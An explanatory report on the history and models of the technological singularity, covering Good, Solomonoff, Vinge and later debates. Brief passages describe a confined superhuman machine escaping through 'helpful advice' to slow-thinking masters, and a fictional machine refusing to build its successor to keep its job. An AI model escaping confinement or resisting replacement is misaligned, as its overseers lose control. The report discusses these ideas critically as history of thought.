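# The technological singularity: where the idea came from, how it was disputed, and how younger people came to regard it

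## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change escapes human prediction or control, usually because machines smarter than people are driving it. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known route to it. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

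The word "singularity" has never had one settled meaning. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine from the literature. In one, progress becomes infinite, while in another, the singularity is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. The word was still vague in 2026, but some people had begun to say that the singularity had already started. That August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", as Kahn reported in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026).

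### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) suggested that "far" could mean at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He measured intelligence purely by what a system does, so his superintelligence need not be conscious.

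Reaching AGI would not by itself be a singularity. *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 guide by Shivam in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, treats AGI as a milestone that could come first. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively arrived. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that a singularity will follow, for instance because each improvement to such machines might be harder to find than the last.

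Recursive self-improvement is supposed to take AI from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems would do the work that produces better AI systems, so each gain would speed up the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive this process, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

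Shivam regards recursive self-improvement as a threshold that people could in principle check, since a system either does it or does not, but in practice it seems to come in degrees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that updates its own code without human help. Anthropic, a rival AI company, says its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's products. But when Anthropic had Claude agents work on an AI safety research problem, people still chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring the answers. Self-improvement there is partly automated, and it is hard to name the day on which it would become fully automated.

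### Infinity and the horizon

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, often because its value goes to infinity. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. The equations of the theory of gravity also give infinite values at the centre of a black hole, which physicists generally take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. Sandberg interprets growth models the same way. If a model of technology or population goes to infinity in some year, factors missing from the model will probably take over before then. He found few people, if any, who thought literally infinite progress was plausible, so the objection that nothing grows forever is true but applies to hardly anyone's views.

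A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that no light or signal can escape from within. The horizon fits Vinge's use of the word better than the infinity at the centre does, because his singularity only requires that the future be impossible to see from here, not that anything become infinite. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon ended in superhuman minds they could not portray. Shivam reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same image in 2026, comparing the singularity to falling into a black hole, where those inside may be unable to tell when they crossed the horizon.

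### How growth can reach infinity on a date

Much of the argument about the singularity is about the shape of growth curves, and the important difference between them is whether and how the doubling time changes.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten, a declared sceptic, gives the example of a bank account. At 1% interest, the balance doubles about every 70 years, whether it starts at ten dollars or ten million. It eventually gets very large, but it never becomes infinite.

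In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Both quantities in the table start at 1 and take 16 years to double for the first time.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year reached, exponential | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| Year reached, hyperbolic | 0 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 31.5 |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 32, because its doubling times of 16, 8, 4, 2 years and so on add up to 32. Its formula is N(t) = C/(T − t), where T is the date at which it becomes infinite and C is a constant (both are 32 in the table). As t approaches T, the divisor approaches zero, so N(t) grows without limit.

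Sandberg gives the more general rule. Let X be the stock of something, say knowledge, and let its growth per year be g·X^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly growth depends on the stock. With φ = 1 the growth is exponential. With any φ above 1 the stock reaches infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the curve in the table. Shrinking doubling times alone do not guarantee this. If successive doublings took 16, 8, 5⅓ and 4 years (16 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the total time would grow without limit and the stock would never become infinite.

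Chalmers describes how machines might produce the halving. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Chalmers says physical limits would stop the process, but he thinks speeds could far exceed the human level first.

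Writers disagree about whether anything grows hyperbolically. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in a comment under the post, arguing that the growth rate of human population had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The long-run record favours Christiano. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) describes the same pattern in the second millennium, when each doubling of population took half as long as the previous one. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population since the birth of Jesus and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, but the curve had stopped fitting long before, since population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

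In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model that allows for random shocks to world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his best-fitting model, output becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. He calls that future impossible and does not offer it as a forecast, and he notes that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Christiano does not believe output will become infinite either, but he leaves open whether growth could climb to 10% or even 100% a year before it hits a limit. He thinks most people would be willing to call that a singularity.

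### Three claims under one name

Growth curves are only part of what people mean by "singularity". In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that machines would match people in about 2029 and merge with them in about 2045, dates that Shivam repeats.

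Vinge's idea of the **event horizon** is that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind. In the strong version, they would make it absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves could play at its level. The claim doesn't depend on the speed of progress, since a superhuman mind that took three centuries to build would be just as unpredictable. The chess example also suggests that "absolutely" is too strong, because a spectator who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still reasonably bet that it will win.

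**The intelligence explosion** is Good's idea. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their improved intelligence to design the next interfaces. The strong version of the claim is that this resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred, and the number keeps rising.

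Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends a smooth curve of progress to 2045, but machines smarter than people arrive in 2029. If the strong horizon claim is right, nobody today can say anything about the following sixteen years. If the strong explosion claim is right, the curve is wrong after 2029, because the designers would then think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and progress should outpace the old trend. To keep the date of 2045, the forecaster has to assume that superhuman designers would not change the pace of design. The horizon and explosion claims also contradict each other, though less obviously. Under the explosion claim, we can predict that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits, while under the horizon claim we can't predict anything about that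 period.

Each claim also needs different evidence. Historical data can support or refute accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks they probably can't do either for an explosion or a horizon. Roodman's data cover twelve thousand years of economic output but include no machine that designed its successor.

Writers also disagree about which meaning is the main one. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's horizon the original. Chalmers takes Good's loop as the core sense, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word in another sense in an October 2026 lecture to the International Monetary Fund, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He meant that AI is speeding up science until people struggle to keep up. He titled the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge, but he also predicted effects on health, infrastructure and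 the world economy, which nobody could do if the singularity were a horizon in Vinge's sense. His claim is closest to the core version of accelerating change, and a listener could accept it while rejecting the other two schools entirely.

### Awareness, belief and approval

Saying that the idea "caught on" can mean that more people have heard of it, that more think it likely, or that more want it to happen. These don't always go together. Felten knew the idea well but did not believe it. Vinge believed it, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, but admitted that he might be more comfortable viewing such events from a thousand years away. Altman believes it and welcomes it. In July 2026 he said that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*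 (2026). Clark believes it has begun and expects great wealth and potentially great peril.

Some people have heard of the singularity but have no opinion on whether machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky complained of people who read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity and came away with none of the three claims, only the impression that some "crazy nerds" expected something huge.

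Whether a survey counts someone as a believer or a sceptic depends on the date in the question. In 2010, for example, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

Counts of news stories or web searches measure awareness at best. To measure belief, researchers have to ask people how likely they think a singularity is, and to measure approval, whether they would welcome it. Belief and approval can move in opposite directions, since alarming news can make a singularity seem both more likely and less welcome. In the rest of this report, "acceptance" means the belief that a singularity is plausible or likely, not awareness or approval of it.

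## What did Good argue in 1965, and who came before him?

Before Good, some people had written about runaway progress and others about machines that would surpass their makers, but few had connected the two. Mahendra Prasad argues in *AI Magazine* that the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model it mathematically. In Good's sense of the term, machines do the designing, and no machine could design anything when Condorcet died in 1794. Prasad's claim therefore holds only if the term also covers the growth of human knowledge.

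In John W. Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines build better machines, but the story gives no reason to think that real machines would do the same. Good knew that fiction writers had the idea before him, and in 1965 he thought it curious that hardly anyone else raised it.

Alan Turing, who worked with Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if people could keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. He did not describe machines designing their own successors in either talk.

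The earliest known use of the word "singularity" for technological change is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam didn't date the conversation or say who came up with the phrase. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the obituary's preceding sentence but not in this one, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. Ulam (1957) described the first draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as "written in haste", though he still had time to change it.

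An essential singularity is wilder than the singularity in 1/x. In any region around the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If the two men meant the technical term, they were probably thinking of unpredictability more than infinite growth. They may also have been joking, because Ulam goes on to recall von Neumann's habit of making ironic remarks about history in mathematical language. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Ulam's sentence supports that reading, since it doesn't mention thinking machines.

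### Good's earlier versions

Good had been working towards his argument for more than a decade. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, already described the explosion. Good wrote that once engineers had a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. This could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

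He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size, which would leave only a short time between having no very good machines and having a great many excellent ones. This was one reason he wanted researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because their weaker programs would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

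Good (1962) set out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would be an "explosive development in science", meaning development far faster than any science had ever seen. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But if the first two were American and Russian, he supposed they would decide to merge.

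### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. It takes up a single paragraph, and one of its premises is missing:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
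4. *Unstated:* each better machine is also a better designer, and greater design ability goes on producing greater design ability without the gains dying away.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition can't be false, and premise 2 is hard to deny. The claim in step 3 that the machine could improve on itself is reasonable if people designed it. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their best design, provided that a better one exists.

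The argument depends most on premise 4. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better at design, that successor designs one 5% better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Each machine is better than the one before it and premises 1 to 3 all hold, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is stronger than his stated premises allow. Chalmers and other philosophers later rebuilt the argument with this premise stated explicitly.

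The closest Good came to discussing whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last was in a note to his 1962 essay. He wrote that a brain above a certain size might have "insuperable problems of organisation", just as businesses and countries can grow too large, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, for instance that a bigger head would make us top-heavy, which would be no obstacle for a machine. This is a fair answer to a worry about size, but it doesn't address the possibility that improvements get harder to find.

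Good did reply to two other objections. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable. The other objection came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, a figure he gave no evidence for.

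### Docility and survival

Good ends the same paragraph by claiming that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, complains that writers almost always leave out this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, puts a full stop after "ever make".

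Leaving out the proviso turns Good's sentence into a promise he didn't make. The explosion could happen whether or not anyone controlled the machines, but people could stop inventing only if the machines kept working for them. The proviso is also odd as a safety plan, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so it would have to be docile before they knew how to make it docile. In 1959 Good had left that job to the builders, who were to give the machines the right aim in advance.

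He opened the paper with a much bolder sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He said little to support it. He wrote that such machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems the machines themselves created, and that they would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat infers that Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, which is plausible because Good first gave the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

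Later in the paper, Good sounded less sure. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He wrote that the machine might also make the human race redundant. He raised other ethical problems, such as whether it could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete.

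### Why he expected it before 2000

The argument only describes what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed. Good separately thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century. His earlier guesses had been bolder. In 1959 he estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (roughly 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion, though he admitted that machines might reach a limit well below human genius. In that case, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women".

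Good's 1965 argument rested partly on hardware. He expected large computers to run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, which would probably make them about a million times faster than the brain. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing many things at once. Its cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, so Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" too. He pictured a huge artificial neural network working with an ordinary computer. The network's units might communicate by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with stronger connections between units that were more closely tuned to each other.

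At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or about £100 million, before seeing the machine work. But he expected that by about 1980, people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants.

Most of the paper is about what would make a machine intelligent, since fast parts alone don't. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that thoughts correspond to "cell assemblies", large groups of neurons that excite one another and briefly keep firing together. One neuron can belong to many assemblies. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that can stay active after the whole assembly has stopped firing. When someone half-notices a few features of a cow, some subassemblies become active without the person being conscious of them.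 If enough of these are active, they set off the full assembly and the person thinks of a cow. Different features can set off the assembly on different occasions.

He used the theory to explain what it is, physically, for a statement to mean something to a listener. The statement leaves certain subassemblies active, and these make some later thoughts more likely and others less so. As a first approximation, he measured its meaning by taking every assembly A that might become active next and calculating

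log [ P(A, if the listener hears that the statement is true) / P(A, if the listener hears that it is false) ].

If the result is zero, the statement makes no difference to whether A comes next. Good could have compared hearing the statement with hearing nothing, but then a statement the listener already believed would have had almost no meaning.

Storing meanings also saves a lot of memory. If each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, linking two propositions by their wordings takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, while linking them by their meanings takes one. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would need to work with meanings, as people do.

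The theory supported the forecast because, if it was right, engineers would not have to solve semantics before building the machine. A large enough network with the right settings could learn language as a child does, through reward and punishment. Good claimed only "intuitive justification" for this belief and said that experiments might disprove the theory. His forecast therefore depended on a hardware trend and an untested account of the brain.

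Good was wrong about the date, since nobody built anything close to an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was more accurate about the design. The language models of the 2020s are large artificial neural networks that learn partly through reinforcement, though they don't use the radio transmitters he described.

### Did Good change his mind?

Barrat reports that Good ended up believing nearly the opposite of his opening sentence. In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, he quoted the sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He called people "lemmings" and wrote that they could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition.

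The evidence for this is thin. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat's book appears to be the only source for the text. Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. He also makes mistakes about Good. He gives Good's year of birth as 1915, while *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) gives 9 December 1916, which fits Barrat's own statement that Good died at 92. Barrat also says that the intelligence explosion "was born" with the talks of 1962, although Good had described it at IBM in 1958. These mistakes don't suggest that Barrat invented the text, since he describes how he obtained it and the two phrases it repeats from the 1965 paper are accurate.

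If the note is genuine, Good did change his mind, but less than it appears, because he had mentioned extermination as early as 1959 and in 1998 wrote only that he "suspects" extinction. His view of international rivalry changed most. In 1962 he thought that American and Russian machines would join together and perhaps lead to world government, but by 1998 he thought that nobody could stop the machines because of rivalry between countries.

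### Solomonoff's equations

Good gave no equations for his intelligence explosion, but Solomonoff (1985) supplied two in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He began with a series of milestones: a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, one that could learn from almost any English text, and one that could solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. Next would come machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and then machines many times more capable.

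The bottleneck was the general theory, which Solomonoff thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, but more likely 2 to 25. If the next steps went quickly, human-level problem solving would arrive between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. He also reported two disappointments with self-improvement, which Good's argument depends on. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat had not yet got his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself, though he remained optimistic.

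The equations describe what happens once machines can do computer science. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

dc/dt = R·x  
d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows at the rate of spending on machines, R, times what the money buys. R = 1 means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to buy machines equal to the entire human community. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that human researchers alone would halve the cost every four years, as he thought they were then doing. Twice as many researchers would halve it every two years. Together the equations give

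dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the computer science community, would cost 100 billion dollars. After forty years of halving, the price would fall to 100 million dollars, so the process could start in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year would then make R = 0.1, and c would become infinite in about 2036. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and took it as a sign that the equations break down. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

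The exact solution for R = 0.1 shows how much that would require:

| Size of the research community (c) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the start | 0 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| Time for computing costs to halve | 4 years | 2 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |

Most of the hundredfold growth comes in the last year or so, and by the end the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks. It is hard to see how anyone could develop and manufacture new hardware that fast. Solomonoff identified the continued fall in costs as the critical part of the equations. For undiscovered technologies, he admitted, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". His second equation is a version of Good's unstated premise, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however far the technology has already come.

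The model also differs from the speed explosion that Chalmers traces to it, because Solomonoff's machines become cheaper and more numerous rather than faster. In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his estimate for the cost of a brain might be 3 to 10 times too low. But he thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

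### Moravec's dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec also relied on falling computing costs. He had written about self-improving thinking machines and a "super-consciousness" in a 1977 article, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. He expected that later, self-improving machines would far surpass people, people would move their minds into humanlike robots, and the machines would leave humanity behind.

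The 2010 date depended on computing power continuing to grow at its existing rate. Even if it did, a forecaster could use that growth to predict only when the hardware would be available, not when anyone would know how to program it. Solomonoff had treated the missing theory as a separate milestone, with a range of up to fifty years. In 1998, ten years after forecasting human-level AI by 2010, Moravec moved the date to 2040 and expected intelligence far beyond it by 2050.

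## What did Vinge add?

Good wrote about what machines would do to invention, while Vinge was more interested in how little people could know about the world afterwards. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that if anyone created a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, so the results would be in some sense unknowable to them.

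In January 1983, Vinge published a 900-word opinion piece on the singularity in the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The piece predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he wrote that science fiction authors who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

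Vinge found another way round the problem in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The characters find an Earth that humanity has long since evolved beyond and left "like an abandoned playground", in the words of the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. They missed the event, so Vinge could write about the time after a singularity without portraying anyone who had gone through it. A novelist's difficulty in portraying superhuman minds is weak evidence about the future, though, because a forecaster does not have to write their thoughts.

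### Four routes and a window

In his 1993 paper, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge gave the idea a fuller argument. He thought technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
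- Biologists improve the human intellect itself.

Good's explosion needed a machine that someone had designed. Vinge described several routes, and he took their number as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could all fail together. In the outline of a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) added a route through "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning networks of very many small devices.

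Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his dates mainly on the hardware trend, and experts disagreed about how far hardware had to go. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes about 15 years to grow by a factor of a thousand and about 50 years, or until 2042, to grow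 by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had surpassed the brain. His dates could therefore be right only if the more pessimistic minority was wrong and the software followed the hardware fairly quickly.

### Why prediction would fail

One of Vinge's reasons was speed. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would outpace humans in the same way. Vinge thought the change might take a month or two, or even a day or two, and could surprise the researchers who set it off while they were "just tweaking some parameters".

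However, speed alone would not make the future unknowable. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it were sped up to do a thousand years of thinking. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, one that might copy and merge parts of itself, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. Vinge thought that human ideas of good and evil assume separate and lasting minds, so even these ideas might not fit. His stronger claim about prediction depends on minds like these, and he admitted that he had only analogies for what they would do.

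Vinge was more willing to make predictions about the years before the singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he joked that he might be losing his imagination with age.

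### Could anyone prevent or confine it?

Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, it would happen. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is close to the view Barrat attributes to Good in 1998, but Vinge applied it to all competitors, not only governments. His argument shows why a ban by one country would be hard to sustain, but he offered less against an agreement that every country could enforce. He only asserted that progress would continue even if all the world's governments were "in deadly fear of it".

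He also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, to confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and still use their results. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute of the masters' time, and could eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. The example depends on the masters acting on the advice, but they would have little reason to keep the machine if they never used its advice.

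Vinge argued that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. He gave no evidence that safety must reduce ability so much. If it reduced ability only a little, or if an unsafe machine was less useful to its owner, competition would not favour the dangerous versions.

Good had hoped for a docile machine. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He saw human extinction as one possible result, but perhaps not the most frightening. Superhuman minds might keep human-level minds as components, some used only to process signals. He thought people could still influence the outcome by choosing how the process began, although it might not be clear which choices would help.

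### Amplifying human intelligence

That was one reason Vinge was interested in what he called intelligence amplification, which would improve people instead of replacing them. He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Engineers could build on the human mind without first working out what a mind is. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

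Some of Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and portable devices that would let people use a network away from a desk. He thought the internet, as a combination of people and machines, might produce a singularity before anything else. Others were much stranger. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but adding one to an adult brain would be extremely difficult, so he suggested experiments in which animal embryos would develop with access to simulated neural structures.

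Vinge did not want less research on AI, since he expected research on AI and on amplification to help each other. He had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but by the end of the paper he was not sure. The first amplified people might form a "rather sinister elite", and they would have the competitiveness that humans evolved over millions of years, while a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

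### The 1998 debate

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea. Good did not, but 13 others did, and Vinge replied. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that anyone could join the discussion from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a futurist movement. Vinge was used to people who doubted that machines could ever match a human mind. These critics mostly accepted that machines could, but objected to his claim that nobody could understand what came next. He had told *Wired* in 1995 that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview included in a collection of predictions at Elon University.

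Hanson disputed the idea that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas we can, and our sciences of mind already cover many kinds of possible mind. Damien Sullivan compared the gap between people and superhumans to that between an old computer and a new one with more memory, not that between a computer and a wristwatch. Hal Finney pointed out that even a butterfly that flies away from people has a crude but useful model of them. We might likewise predict the few things about superhumans that mattered most to us.

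The physicist Michael Nielsen said that a prediction can be useful without being certain. In 1996, for example, it was reasonable to think Clinton would very likely beat Dole, though nobody knew for sure. Physics also limits what any mind can do, and very probably rules out sending signals faster than light. Bostrom's objection was especially awkward for Vinge, who had urged people in 1993 to try to make the singularity go well. People would have no reason to try if they could know nothing about the world afterwards. Bostrom thought they could learn something about that world by asking what values the builders would give their machines.

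In his replies, Vinge conceded much of the argument and reduced his position to two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it produced would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He now found it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, but have extraordinarily good intuition because so much was going on beneath it. He still believed the stronger claim, but only as an intuition. He also agreed that the word "singularity" wrongly suggested something infinite.

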